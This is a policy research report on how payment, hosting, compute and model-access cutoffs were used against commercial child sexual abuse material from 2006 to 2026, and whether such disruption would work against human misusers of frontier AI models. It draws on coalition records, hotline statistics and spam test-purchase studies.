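# Cutting off payments, hosting, compute and model access: does the method used against commercial child exploitation work against AI misuse?

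## How payments, hosting, compute and model access can be cut off

Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) means images or videos of the sexual abuse of children. Websites that sell it need a bank to take card payments, a company to run the servers and another to register the domain name. Since 2006, when card networks and banks formed a coalition with child-protection bodies, private companies have worked together to withdraw payments and hosting from these sites, guided by reports from hotlines, investigators and police. This report is about whether that approach, referred to here as the disruption model, would also work against people who misuse frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day.

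People who use AI models to write malware, run frauds or produce fake nude images also depend on companies. They usually rent either access to the model or the machine it runs on, and the provider can cut them off.

The disruption model relies on chokepoints, which are services that an activity needs and few suppliers provide. If those suppliers withdraw, the activity stops or slows. The model can fail through displacement, when the activity moves to another supplier, site or method instead of declining.

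### A card payment

When a buyer enters a card number on a site's checkout page, the seller (the merchant) sends the number and the price to a payment processor, a company that handles card payments for merchants. The processor passes them to the acquirer, the bank that holds the merchant's card account. The acquirer then sends a request across a card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, to the issuing bank, which gave the buyer the card. The issuing bank can check the amount, the buyer's available money, the acquirer's identity and country, and a code for the merchant's line of business (5912 for a pharmacy). If it approves the payment, it sets the money aside and pays the acquirer about a day later, in a batch with other payments. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) describes this sequence and adds that, in practice, sales organisations often stand between the merchant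 and the acquirer, and some process several merchants' sales through one account, which hides who is selling what.

Any of these companies can stop the payment, but the effects differ. An issuing bank can refuse to pay, but only for its own cardholders. A processor or acquirer can close the merchant's account, which stops card sales until the merchant finds another provider. The card network acts through the acquirer. It writes the rules, fines banks that break them and can expel a bank as a last resort. Mastercard's *Anti-Piracy Policy* refers to rules that bar merchants from submitting, and acquirers from accepting, any transaction that is illegal or that Mastercard thinks could damage its brand. In 2021, Mastercard announced in *Protecting our network, protecting you* that banks would also have to certify that sellers of adult content have effective controls.

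Acquirers also have to pay if a merchant disappears and buyers demand refunds. Banks and processors that accept risky merchants therefore commonly hold back 10% of each merchant's revenue for 90 to 180 days, according to McCoy and colleagues, and a merchant facing a complaint of criminal activity can lose all the money held back.

*Click Trajectories*, a 2011 paper by Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, saw more promise in acting through the banks that issue buyers' cards than through acquirers, the banks that take payments for sellers. The researchers traced the suppliers behind nearly a billion web addresses that had arrived in spam, and placed more than 100 orders with the shops that sold the pills, replica watches and pirated software. Many of the acquirers were in countries such as Azerbaijan and Latvia, and the researchers thought that persuading those banks to drop a seller would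 probably take longer than the seller needed to find a new bank. They thought American issuing banks could instead refuse to settle certain types of transaction with any acquirer that a test purchase had exposed, and could update their list of blocked acquirers faster than sellers could open accounts. The researchers expected political trouble, though they pointed out that American issuers had already done something similar with online gambling.

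### A website

A website depends on a domain registrar, which registers its name, and a hosting provider, which runs the servers that store it. Many sites also use a content delivery network (CDN), which puts its own servers between the site and its visitors, keeps temporary copies of pages so that they load faster, and usually absorbs attacks.

The American company Cloudflare sells hosting, domain registration and content delivery network (CDN) services, and its *Transparency Report* for the second half of 2025 describes what it can do in each role. As a host, Cloudflare can disable the offending material, which it says elsewhere takes the material offline at least until someone republishes it. As a registrar, it can act only on a whole domain, including any lawful pages. As a CDN, it cannot delete anything because the files sit on another company's machines, and a site it blocks becomes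 reachable again once the site stops using Cloudflare's network. Cloudflare's *Our approach to abuse* notes that American and European law draw similar distinctions between storing content, caching it and merely carrying it.

Cloudflare concludes that complaints about content belong with the host. The ADL, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism and extremism, disagrees. It points out that the security service keeps sites running through attacks that would otherwise knock them offline. I see no contradiction in the facts here, only in the

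 emphasis: losing a CDN hurts a site that has determined attackers and cannot find another CDN, and hardly touches one that has neither problem. Nor does Cloudflare apply its general argument to child abuse material. In those six months it ended service, CDN service included, to 1,337 domains that either failed to remove verified CSAM or existed to spread it. The figure counts terminations. How many of the sites reappeared with another supplier is a separate matter, on which the company gives no number.

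### A request to an AI model

When a user types a question into a writing app, the app maker's software adds its own instructions and sends the text to a model API, along with a key that identifies the app maker's account. A model API is the interface through which customers send requests to a model that stays on the developer's or a cloud company's servers. The model runs on specialised chips in a data centre, and the answer comes back by the same route.

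AI developers often supply their models through another company. For *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) collected some 13,000 public documents on who supplies whom in the industry. In their data, ByteDance gets access to OpenAI's models under a licence from Microsoft's cloud, and IBM rents models from OpenAI when its clients' applications need a larger one. Other intermediaries are resellers, some of them unauthorised.

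The app maker can ban the customer, and the cloud platform or reseller can close the app maker's account. The model developer can refuse a single request or revoke the app's key, and the owner of the data centre can stop serving the model developer altogether. Cutting off a business further up this chain affects more bystanders. Revoking an app's key cuts off all of its users, and a model developer that lost its data centres would lose all of its customers.

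Different companies in the same chain know different things. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) describes app makers as sending inputs to a model and receiving outputs without necessarily seeing how the model works internally. The model developer receives the text under the app maker's account and may not know who typed it.

Much of the comparison with payments depends on whether a customer loses model access or compute. Cloud compute is processing power rented from a provider's data centre to train or run AI models. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) defines "compute providers" as companies that rent out hardware for customers to use as they choose, which excludes companies that offer only ready-made models. Customers cut off from a model API lose the model because they never held a copy, while those cut off from cloud compute lose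 only the machines and can load the same software onto another supplier's.

Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model and run it on their own or rented hardware. Once people have copies, the developer can't withdraw their access. The only supplier that can still act is the one renting out the compute, and a user with a good enough computer at home doesn't need that supplier.

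Compute suppliers can see little of what their customers do. According to Heim and colleagues, suppliers have billing records and basic technical data on how customers use the hardware. That is probably enough to tell a large training run from other work and to measure its size, but identifying the training data would take direct access to the customer's code and data. Heim and colleagues proposed customer checks on compute with frontier development in mind, and size is a useful signal for that purpose. However, somebody making abusive images on one rented chip looks much like any other small customer. The company running the model API is best placed to notice misuse, but it cannot cut off people who have downloaded models. A cloud company might be able to, though it mostly cannot see what they are doing.

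### What a cutoff needs

The usual starting point is how few companies dominate a service. Levchenko and colleagues found that three banks handled payments for over 95% of the spam-advertised goods in their study. In cloud computing, Amazon, Google and Microsoft took 67% of business spending on infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, according to CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026*. I doubt the two figures are comparable, because market share doesn't show where else customers could go. Three banks out of thousands became a chokepoint because so few others would knowingly take the business. The remaining third of the cloud market includes plenty of alternatives, and some are growing fast. Synergy Research Group's *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion* reports that CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, went from almost nothing to more than $1.5 billion in quarterly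 revenue within two years.

In another measure of concentration, Cen and colleagues count publicly documented business ties. They find compute and hardware about as concentrated as a market of 18 equally sized firms, and models about as concentrated as a market of 28. They think revenue figures would probably show more concentration.

Replacement must also be slow or expensive. The two spam studies allow a direct comparison between layers, at the prices of 2010 to 2012:

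| What the seller loses | Alternatives | Time and cost to replace |
|---|---|---|
| Domain name | About 900 accredited registrars | Minutes, and a few dollars at most |
| Hosting | Thousands of providers, plus millions of hijacked computers | Available on demand; hosts that ignore complaints charged from $30 a month |
| Merchant account | Few banks willing to take the business | Days to weeks, and possibly hundreds of thousands of dollars in held-back revenue |

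Almost 40% of the spam-advertised domains came from a single Russian registrar, but sellers could have switched to another. A count of current suppliers would therefore have overstated how effective it would be to target registrars.

Someone then has to recognise the abuse, which is unusually easy with CSAM. A trained analyst can usually identify it on sight, and the law in most countries forbids it. A site that sells it to the public is also open to investigators, who can make a test purchase to identify the acquirer. Payment companies need this outside help because, as Payment Expert's *Why payments firms are being pulled into AI accountability debates* observes, a transaction labelled "digital content" gives them little information about what was sold. Requests to a model API, by contrast, are private, so hotlines cannot find them. They can also be ambiguous, since a thief and a company's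 own security staff may use identical words to ask for the weak point in a piece of software.

Suppliers also have to act together, or a customer refused by one can go to another. In *Gatekeepers*, the legal scholar Kraakman (1986) asked when the law should hold people liable for misconduct they did not commit but might have been able to prevent. Card networks have partly answered that question by contract, since their rules bind every member bank. Even so, what the networks refuse depends a good deal on the law. Mastercard's rules allow it to refuse whatever it thinks bad for the brand, yet the company said in *Clarifying recent headlines on gaming content* (2025) that it allows all lawful purchases. AI developers have no equivalent of the card network above them, and much of what they forbid is set out in their own terms of service, which need not match a competitor's.

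A cutoff can affect a business without closing it. When Visa and Mastercard withdrew from Pornhub in 2020, the site removed millions of videos within days and tightened its verification, according to Payment Expert. But Pornhub was a legal company with a lot to lose and, unlike a criminal operator, it had a lawful version of its business to fall back on, so the threat of losing card payments gave it a reason to change.

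The last requirement is that the abuser depends on the service. Card payments brought in over 95% of the revenue of one large online pharmacy that McCoy and colleagues cite, because Western customers carry Visa and Mastercard and a seller cannot easily persuade them to pay another way. An AI misuser who sells nothing has no customers to accommodate and can use any model that is good enough. How good the substitute is depends on the task. CFG's *Beyond the binary* puts the time open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones at only a few months. That delay may matter a lot to someone who needs the very best model, but losing access to a closed model would not stop someone who can do the same work with last year's.

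### The arithmetic of replacement

Levchenko and colleagues describe the damage from a cutoff as the sum of two things: what it costs to replace the lost service, and the revenue that the operator forgoes in the meantime. A little algebra turns this into a test of survival. Say an operator earns r a day while in service and has running costs of k a day throughout. Every T days a supplier cuts the operator off. Finding a replacement takes t days and costs c. Over one such cycle the operator earns money on T - t days, and stays in business while

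r(T - t) > c + kT

In an invented example with r = $1,000, k = $300, T = 30 and c = $5,000, each cycle costs the operator $5,000 + (30 × $300) = $14,000. If a replacement takes 20 days, as it might with a bank, the operator earns $10,000 in the remaining 10 days and loses $4,000. If it takes one day, as with a server, the operator earns $29,000 and makes a profit of $15,000. The operator breaks even if a replacement takes 16 days.

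Cutting the operator off more often can have the same effect as making each replacement take longer. If t stays at one day but the operator is cut off every 8 days instead of every 30, income per cycle falls to $7,000 against costs of $7,400. Cutting off even a service that is quick to replace can therefore make the operation unprofitable, if someone is willing to find the operator again every week and each replacement still costs $5,000. Replacing a domain name costs only a few dollars, so costs would be about $2,400 per cycle and the operator would still make a profit.

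The model is crude, and its errors run in both directions. Held-back revenue belongs in c and grows over the life of the account, so losing an old merchant account costs more than losing a new one. But many costs stop when sales stop. Spammers who advertised pharmacies typically worked for a 40% commission, which the pharmacy owed only on sales, so r should be read as what remains after such costs. Margins can be thin. Slides by Savage (2013), one of the researchers on both spam studies, give an example with 70.8% direct costs, 12.8% indirect costs and 16.3% profit. The inequality also covers only one operator. If that operator fails and its customers go to a competitor, the total amount of abuse may not change.

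The inequality does not cover abusers who are not after money. In 2025 a Europol operation uncovered a platform for AI-generated child abuse material whose users, according to investigators, made only "symbolic online payments". When r is close to zero, the inequality fails on the first day, with or without a cutoff, yet these abusers carry on because they cover the costs from their wages or, in the case of a government agency, from its budget. For them, it is more useful to measure time with access. If replacing a service takes 20 days, they have access for 10 days in 30, and if it takes one day, they have access for 29. This measure assumes they need the service continuously, but someone who wants one set of fake images of a classmate, or one working piece of malware, may need it only for an afternoon.

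## The financial coalitions against commercial child sexual abuse material, 2006 to 2026

In July 2005 Richard Shelby, who chaired the US Senate's banking committee, brought financial companies together with two American child-protection organisations. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs the CyberTipline, a national hotline for reports of crimes against children. Its sister organisation, the International Centre for Missing & Exploited Children (ICMEC), works with other countries. Investigators had recently identified 70,000 people paying $29.95 a month by credit card for images of sexual assaults on small children. In March 2006 the two centres and the companies announced the Financial Coalition Against Child Pornography.

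Ernie Allen, who ran both centres and chaired the coalition, said in Marketplace's *Business world steps up fight against child porn* (2006) that its strength came from the willingness of fierce competitors to work together. By September it had 23 members, including Visa, Mastercard, American Express, Bank of America, PayPal, Microsoft and Yahoo. Allen told the Senate in his progress report, *Combating Child Pornography by Eliminating Pornographers' Access to the Financial Payment System* (2006), that they handled 87% of American payments by dollar value. The coalition aimed to eradicate the commercial trade by 2008. Allen thought the police could never arrest everyone involved, so the coalition would try to make the business riskier and unprofitable. Membership later reached 35, and a fact sheet on the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's website lists Google, Western Union and the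 domain registrar GoDaddy among the new members.

No law required the companies to join, and some had started on their own. Visa had been paying an outside firm to look for sellers since 2002. E-Commerce Times traced the approach to Britain, where banks could already close the accounts of people who had paid known sites. But Congress was pressing the industry to act. At a House hearing in September 2006, Representative Bart Stupak complained that financial companies' checks had been inadequate and said that Congress must step in if they could not or would not stop the payments (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, *Deleting Commercial Pornography Sites from the Internet*, 2006).

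### From a report to a closed account

A case began when somebody reported a site to the CyberTipline or a card company's search found one. Visa's contractor searched the web around the clock for pages that displayed the Visa logo and showed signs of selling CSAM. An NCMEC analyst then reviewed each reported site to confirm that the images were illegal. In a trial from 7 July to 9 September 2006, the CyberTipline received 422 reports of commercial sites, which the analysts reduced to 99 distinct sites.

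Next, the card networks had to find out who was taking the money. A card logo on a checkout page proves very little, so Visa's contractor tried to make a purchase. If the payment went through, Visa could tell which acquirer had submitted it. Mastercard made similar checks, largely by hand, and passed the results to NCMEC.

The police decided first whether to take a case. If they took it, the card companies could leave the account open and help collect evidence. Golinsky (2006), a Mastercard lawyer who testified at the same Senate hearing as Allen, explained that closing an account can tip off the seller and cause investigators to lose evidence. If the police declined, each payment service on the site received a notice and worked to cut the seller off.

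The card networks had power over the acquirers at this stage. Visa gave an acquirer seven days to close the account and then fined it. For repeated offences, it could stop the bank from signing up internet merchants, make it drop the ones it had, and finally take away its licence. Visa's representative told the House committee that some acquirers were slow to act in the early years until they were fined. Mastercard could also make an acquirer bear the cost of the illegal transactions.

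The Regpay case shows why the police came first. Regpay was a company in Belarus that processed subscriptions for other people's CSAM sites. A firm in Florida handled the card payments, the money went to a bank in Latvia, and Americans made most of the nearly 300,000 transactions. The investigation and trial took about three years and led to roughly 200 convictions across the United States, including those of buyers. Christopher Christie, the federal prosecutor in charge, told the House committee that the case had depended on Visa and Mastercard supplying transaction data as the payments happened. Closing the merchant account at the start would have cut off that data.

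Secrecy also caused problems. E-gold, a digital currency backed by gold, had a reputation in Congress as a haven for the trade in child sexual abuse material. Its founder, Douglas Jackson, said that law-enforcement agencies used to withhold the names of abusive sites from his company because they presumed it was complicit. He said that after NCMEC helped improve relations and the agencies began to share the names, payments for the material through e-gold fell by 98% in a year. The figure was Jackson's own, and he had an interest in reporting a large fall, but he invited the committee to send someone to check it.

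The time a seller needed to recover is much harder to estimate. James Plitt of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement said a typical organisation had separate groups for the advertising pages, the payments and overall control. The advertising pages could be running in several places within a day. The members' site held far more material and was harder to upload, but its operators generally moved it to a new server every 30 days anyway. The people handling payments could work for several organisations at once and used e-gold, PayPal, Western Union and ordinary card accounts. All 99 sites in the 2006 trial offered more than one way to pay, so losing one did not necessarily interrupt sales.

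None of the witnesses said how long it took or how much it cost to replace a merchant account. Researchers later measured this for spam pharmacies and attack-for-hire sites. The closest evidence comes from Europe, where investigators found a seller who had changed payment supplier up to three times. Companies that dropped a customer did not tell one another, so the seller could apply to the next one.

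### Europe, Asia and the hotlines

A European Financial Coalition followed in March 2009, funded by the European Commission and led by a British police agency. Visa Europe and Mastercard jointly chaired its payments group. Membership grew from 11 organisations to 29 during a 14-month pilot, but the European Financial Coalition's *14 months on* (2010) reports that only seven countries' police forces took part in its law-enforcement group and that no internet service provider formally joined. A database meant to collect reports of commercial sites from across Europe held only British reports, partly because some national hotlines would not share theirs. Europol, the EU's police agency, later became the coalition's chair.

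ICMEC also runs an Asia-Pacific coalition, which has focused more on people who pay to watch abuse live. In 2025 it published a guide to help financial firms recognise these payments, with contributions from HSBC, Western Union and the Philippine and Australian financial-crime authorities (ICMEC, *Launch of Child Protection Toolkit for Financial Institutions*, 2025).

The hotlines find most of the material. Britain's is the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), which belongs to an international network called INHOPE. When an analyst confirms that a page is illegal, the hotline normally tells the police, the hosting provider or both, and the provider takes the page down. If the server is abroad, the hotline sends the report to the hotline in that country. The European Financial Coalition (2015) reports in its second follow-up assessment that in 2013 INHOPE's members passed 97% of reports to the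 police within a day, and that providers in the EU removed 80% of the material within three days, up from 56% in 2012.

The IWF's *Protect your financial services from online child sexual abuse* describes a separate service for financial companies. When a site displays a member's brand, the IWF sends that member an alert with the email addresses, merchant numbers and transaction amounts involved. Merchant numbers are especially useful because they directly identify an account. But the IWF cannot get past a site's payment page to see where the money really goes. In Europe only the police may make test purchases, and some EU countries do not allow even that. INHOPE's data for 2013 show the effect. Its hotlines logged 5,236 addresses suspected of selling CSAM and recorded a money-transfer service on 266, card payments on 135 and a digital wallet on 102. Even if none of these overlap, the hotlines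 had identified a payment method for fewer than one address in ten.

### The legal basis

Possessing or selling CSAM is a crime in most countries, and the images have no lawful use outside police and hotline work. A bank that closes a seller's account therefore takes nothing legitimate from the seller or the buyers. Fewer countries had such laws when the coalition began. In a 2007 newspaper article, *In child pornography, fight harder*, Allen counted 136 countries where possession was not a crime. Mastercard covered these gaps by contract, banning the transactions from its network regardless of local law.

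Some companies must also report CSAM. American federal law, for example, requires Cloudflare to report CSAM on its services to the CyberTipline and to give the address of the server that stores the files. A content delivery network hides its customers' hosts, but with this address a hotline in the country where the server is located can take over.

Banks have a different obligation under money-laundering law. They must report transactions that look connected to the proceeds of certain crimes, known as predicate offences. ICMEC's *Addressing Online Child Sexual Exploitation (OCSE) in Three Aspects* (2025) summarises a study of 27 countries. Six, including the United States and the Philippines, list online child sexual exploitation by name as a predicate offence, and another 14 count any crime as one. Saudi Arabia had not made online child sexual exploitation a crime. A duty to report a payment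 is weaker than a duty to stop it, however, and ICMEC still describes the financial coalition as a "coalition of the willing".

Companies that store files can recognise known images automatically. Police or hotline staff compute a digital fingerprint, called a hash, from each confirmed image, and the companies compare their customers' files with a shared list of hashes. This works particularly well against commercial sites because they mostly sell old material. The European coalition's analysts found in 2010 that new images very rarely appeared on such sites, and the IWF was still finding largely recycled content a few years later. New images, including AI-generated ones, match nothing on the list until somebody has confirmed them. The lists are of little use to payment companies, which never see the images.

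Even the law on CSAM is unclear in some cases. So-called child modelling sites show clothed children in suggestive poses, which some EU countries treat as CSAM and others do not. These sites often share a web domain with plainly illegal sites and show the same children.

### How large was the trade?

Early in the campaign, Allen told the Senate that the consultancy McKinsey had estimated commercial CSAM at several billion dollars a year worldwide. Wolf (2010), in *Child-porn industry using web-based system to move funds*, gave an estimate of $20 billion.

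In the case that had prompted the coalition, the operators would have taken about $25 million if all 70,000 customers had paid for a full year. A $20 billion market would need about 800 businesses of that size. NCMEC estimated in 2006 that there were more than 1,000 commercial sites, but American investigators kept finding that the same people ran many of them. The $20 billion figure could therefore be right only if nearly every seller was as big as the biggest ones known.

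In 2010 the European coalition's analysts looked at seven operations in Europe and the United States whose organisers the police had arrested or were investigating. They could estimate profits for four:

- €8,500 a year
- €40,000 a year
- €55,000 over rather more than three years
- €1.4 million over seven years, from a seller who worked in an unusual way

That comes to less than €270,000 a year for all four together. The analysts thought most sellers made hundreds of thousands of euros in total, and rarely millions. Only two of the seven were organised criminal networks, and at least two had organisers with a sexual interest in children, who might have shared the images for free if they could not sell them. The analysts thought organised crime probably stayed away because the money was too little for the risk, rather than out of scruple, since such groups traffic children.

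Seven cases is a very small sample, and sellers who get caught may be the careless or minor ones. By 2010 Visa had also been closing accounts for eight years and the police had arrested thousands of buyers, so a successful campaign could also explain the low profits. Some earlier businesses were bigger. The Landslide site in Texas, which police shut down around 1999, made millions of dollars a year, although much of that came from legal adult pornography. The chairman of the House hearing said an imprisoned payment processor had cleared more than $300,000 a month. A reasonable reading is that there were a number of multi-million-dollar sellers around 2000 and few or none by 2010. That would be a real decline, but a much smaller one than the destruction of a $20 billion industry.

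### What happened to card sales

ICMEC says on its page about the *U.S. Financial Coalition Against Child Sexual Exploitation*, the coalition's present name, that buying CSAM with credit cards "has been virtually eliminated globally". It gives no figures, but it does offer as evidence that sites now steer buyers to more complicated ways of paying, which may put some of them off. In a 2024 submission to the International Telecommunication Union, ICMEC made the weaker claim that card purchases had been "drastically reduced".

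ICMEC is probably right on the narrow point about cards. In August 2006 Visa's contractor was examining over 11 million sites a day and found two that sold CSAM and actually accepted Visa. It had found nine since January. Mastercard reported that the overwhelming majority of sites showing its logo could not take its cards. In 2014 police specialists across Europe told the European coalition that card payments were still falling, and Visa and Mastercard confirmed it. All these counts miss sellers who disguise themselves successfully, for example as an apparently lawful shop that submits the payments as being for something else. In *Working with online payments services*, Peachment (2017) of the IWF still listed this method among the ways offenders bought material.

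By September 2006, however, Visa had found only nine such sites that year, and the coalition had just finished its trial. Most of the drop in card acceptance must therefore have happened earlier, through the card networks' own programmes and the big police operations. The coalition added a way for payment companies to alert each other to a site, so that a seller removed by Visa could not carry on unnoticed at PayPal or e-gold.

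The number of sites also seems to have fallen, though the size of the fall depends on the list. A monitoring company that worked for the payment industry identified 280 commercial sites with explicit material in 2007, 649 in 2008 and about 293 in 2009. It had found 77 by the time of the 2010 assessment. The European coalition described this as a fall of 88% from the peak, but that compares part of 2010 with all of 2008. The 77 sites were found in seven months, and the same rate over a full year would give about 132, a fall of 80%. A separate database of British reports recorded 276 sites in the last five months of 2009 and 61 in the first seven months of 2010, an even steeper fall in the monthly rate.

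The company also rechecked its archive of 14,579 suspect addresses over five days in August 2010 and found only 46 that were live and showed relevant images. The low count is weak evidence that the trade had shrunk, because sellers changed addresses constantly and most old addresses would be dead even in a flourishing market. Of the 46 sites, 24 sold material or claimed to. Twenty of those were child modelling sites, two offered drawn or computer-made images, and two were nudist sites. The company saw none of the big "brands", meaning groups of near-identical sites under one operator, that had dominated the trade. But the IWF had identified ten active brands that same year, so the company's crawlers were missing some sellers.

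The European coalition's analysts credited the decline partly to police action, free images and the public's growing familiarity with file-sharing. They concluded that either the market had moved to more private parts of the internet, where people mostly swapped images without paying, or sellers had become better at hiding. By 2015, police specialists believed that very little CSAM was still paid for, though there was some evidence that a new paid trade had appeared on anonymising networks such as Tor, mainly in recent or made-to-order material. The coalition accepted that card payments had largely disappeared from the trade, but warned that the trade itself had not necessarily shrunk and described it as "evolving towards new digital environments".

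This kind of displacement could make things worse for children. Christie told the House committee in 2006 that some sites were already accepting new abuse images from members instead of money, which gave people a reason to produce them. The European analysts found that the most dangerous offenders, those who abuse children in order to make images, tended to gather in closed groups where members traded images to gain status. Neither source shows that card closures drove anyone into such groups, and free exchange was spreading regardless. Still, a fall in the number of commercial sites does not show whether fewer children were being harmed.

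The 2015 assessment also shows that closing one account might achieve little. The IWF counted 575 brands in operation in 2013, 347 of them new, and traced them all to eight distributors. A distributor with dozens of brands can lose several with little effect on its business. Arresting the distributor ends all of its brands at once, which is another argument for giving the police first choice.

### The Internet Watch Foundation's counts

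The main public figures for recent years come from the IWF. It calls a page commercial if somebody appears to have made or used the images for financial gain. The numbers below are from its *Commercial content* for 2022 and 2023, *Commercial URLs* for 2024 and *Analysis of Commercial Sites* for 2025.

| Year | Commercial webpages | Share of all confirmed webpages |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 28,933 | 11% |
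| 2023 | 8,076 | 3% |
| 2024 | 7,028 | 2% |
| 2025 | 15,031 | 5% |

The IWF's 2025 totals are counts of webpages, as in the other years, although it sometimes calls them "sites" or "reports". One seller can account for hundreds of pages. The IWF counts pages that only link to or advertise CSAM, as well as those that display it.

The IWF's count fell by 72% in 2023 because sellers stopped keeping their pictures in separate image stores. Until then, the IWF had to remove each picture twice and counted it twice. The fall therefore does not show that the trade shrank.

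The doubling in 2025 is just as hard to interpret. In 2024, 2,196 pages offered images for direct sale and 4,832 made money indirectly, for instance through advertising, paid links or premium accounts. In 2025, direct-sale pages, the kind a payment cutoff could affect, fell 29% to 1,550, while indirect pages rose to 13,481. The whole increase therefore came from pages where there may be no sale for a bank to block.

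The IWF still finds pages that offer card payment, at 42 addresses in 2024 and 148 in 2025. Since at least 2006, a card logo on a page has been poor evidence that the seller can take cards. The two figures also may not be comparable. The 2024 figures for cards, money transfers and virtual currency add up exactly to the number of pages with visible payment details, which suggests that each page was counted once. The 2025 figures add up to more than all the direct-sale pages, which suggests that some pages were counted under several payment methods. Even so, a few test purchases at the 148 addresses would be worthwhile before anyone repeats the claim that card sales are virtually extinct.

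The counts also depend on who searches for the sites. Since 2022 the IWF has followed a type of site that rewards buyers with free material for spreading an invitation link, often in the comments under unrelated videos. In 2025 it assessed 10,004 reports of these sites, 98% of them from the public. More than half concerned pages that the IWF had already dealt with, and only 999 showed or led to CSAM. Analysts have since drawn up a list of keywords to search for these sites themselves. The searches will help them find pages sooner, but will also raise the count even if the number of sites stays the same. They cannot explain much of the 2025 increase, because nearly all of that year's reports came from the public.

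Nothing suggests that the coalitions reduced the total amount of abuse material online. The IWF confirmed 8,844 pages in 2009 and 311,610 in 2025, about 35 times as many. Better detection must account for some of that growth, and at least 95% of the 2025 pages were non-commercial, so payment companies had no payments to block.

### Bitcoin and livestreams

In January 2014 the IWF found a site that sold CSAM only for bitcoin. By July it had found 22 such sites, all on websites the sellers had hacked. By 2025 virtual currencies were the most common payment option where the IWF could see payment details, appearing on 1,002 web addresses, compared with 901 for money-transfer services.

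A bitcoin payment passes through no acquirer or card network, so no company can enforce a deadline like Visa's seven days. The nearest equivalent is the exchange where a buyer gets the currency or a seller converts it into ordinary money. Exchanges can close accounts and are often subject to money-laundering law, but they see only a transfer between two addresses and need to be told which ones belong to a CSAM seller. The IWF passes on the cryptocurrency details it collects for this purpose. Neither the IWF nor ICMEC has published figures on how many accounts were closed as a result, or how soon the sellers returned.

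In pay-per-view abuse, a buyer, usually in a richer country, pays a facilitator who lives with or near the child, then watches the abuse over an ordinary video call. The Philippines is the best-documented centre. World Childhood Foundation's *Follow the money* (2025) cites research suggesting that up to half a million children there may have been affected in 2022. The stream is usually encrypted and often leaves no recording, so there is no page for a hotline to find or known image to match, and the payment may be the only lasting trace.

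Payments for child sexual abuse are hard to detect. Most victims in one charity's research reported getting between $11.50 and $46 a session, and a child recruited by a middleman might get less than $5. Police told the European coalition to expect transfers under $100, once or twice a week, to someone in South-East Asia with no obvious family tie to the sender. Charitable gifts and many of the sums overseas workers send home look much the same. Reports of suspicious transactions linked to this abuse rose 150-fold in the Philippines between 2018 and 2022. Much of that rise could be due to banks learning what to look for, and it is impossible to tell from the reports alone how much the abuse itself grew.

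A facilitator also has little to lose from a cutoff. Someone with a phone and a way to collect cash has almost no running costs, and a relative could pick up the next transfer. In these cases, payment records are more useful for tracing people than for blocking payments. Investigators who know one facilitator's account can see who else has been paying into it, and perhaps find the other buyers and the children.

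### Should banks have to act?

In February 2026 the International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), a research body based in Zurich, reviewed more than 100 studies from the past decade on preventing and prosecuting these crimes. IPIE's *Detecting, Deterring, Investigating and Prosecuting Technology-Facilitated Child Sexual Exploitation and Abuse* (2026) calls financial systems "the most underused leverage point". Few of the measures studied interrupted payments, and most traced the money after the harm was done. IPIE also found gaps in the evidence on payment disruption and long-term outcomes.

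These findings fit poorly with ICMEC's account that its mission has been accomplished. Part of the difference is scope, since ICMEC is talking about cards and websites while the review includes livestreaming, grooming and blackmail. But after twenty years, there is still no good study comparing what happened to sellers who lost their accounts and those who kept them. The reviewers therefore had little evidence of the actual effects of payment disruption, and "underused" is a judgement about its potential.

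The IPIE review nevertheless recommends that legislators extend the duty to report suspicious transactions to digital payment and gift platforms and, where appropriate, require financial firms to disrupt flagged transactions. The IWF is also asking legislators for legal duties to detect, take down and report payment links that lead to CSAM.

The history gives some support to the case for legislation. Visa's reluctant acquirers complied once Visa fined them, while the European coalition, which had no power to fine its members, had trouble getting them to commit time. Legislation could also let payment companies warn each other about sellers they have dropped. In 2010 the European members were still looking for a lawful way to do this. Blocking a payment link on a confirmed CSAM page is fairly safe, but blocking a $40 transfer to Manila is not, because the transfer may be legitimate. A bank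 that faced a penalty for every abusive payment it let through would have good reason to stop many legitimate ones.

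## Spam pharmacies and attack-for-hire sites: payment cutoffs that were measured

In Europe only the police may make a test purchase from a site that sells CSAM, which is one reason researchers know so little about what happens to sellers after they lose a payment account. Spam is easier to study because a university can order herbal pills from a spammer, find out which bank took the money, and order again a month later to see whether the bank has changed. From 2010, researchers at American universities made test purchases of counterfeit goods in this way, and some of them later studied websites that carry out cyberattacks for a fee. Their papers show how long accounts lasted and what sellers did when they lost them.

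### From a spam email to a bank

Levchenko and colleagues collected the web addresses in spam sent between August and October 2010. Their software visited almost 15 million of them and grouped pages with similar text. The shops selling pharmaceuticals, replicas and software used 69,002 domain names but belonged to only 45 businesses, known as affiliate programmes. An affiliate programme designs the shops, takes the payments and arranges delivery, while spammers bring in customers for a commission. Thousands of shops with different names can therefore depend on a single merchant account.

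A single spam sale often involved several countries. One email advertising Viagra led to a domain name registered in Russia and a shop on a server in Brazil. The payment page was on a machine in Turkey, the bank was in Azerbaijan, and the parcel came from India ten days later.

To identify the banks, the researchers used a new prepaid Visa card for each order and got the payment records from the company that issued the cards. Of 120 attempted orders, a bank approved 76, and 56 ended in a completed payment. From the 76 approved orders, the researchers identified 13 acquirers. To limit the harm, they bought only non-prescription products and software that their university already had a licence for, and they paid no programme more than $277.

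They extrapolated their best-known result, that three banks handled over 95% of the spam-advertised goods, from these few dozen orders. The estimate assumes that all of a programme's shops used the same bank, which repeat orders contradicted only twice. It also weights each programme by how much spam advertised it, so a programme that sent a lot of spam but sold very little counts for too much.

The researchers kept ordering for another four months. Many programmes changed banks in that time, but only one of the banks was new to the researchers. Sellers could evidently move, but only among a small group of banks, and hardly anyone had yet made a concerted attempt to cut them off from those banks.

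### Complaints from brand owners

By 2011, drug and software companies, the card networks and the White House's intellectual property office had agreed on a faster way to deal with counterfeits. A company bought a product sold under its brand from a suspicious site and sent the evidence to the card network. The network identified the acquirer and told it to deal with the merchant or face a fine. In June 2011 Visa raised its fines and named counterfeit goods and unlawful sales of prescription drugs as examples of banned transactions. It also required acquirers that signed up new high-risk internet merchants to have $100 million in equity capital.

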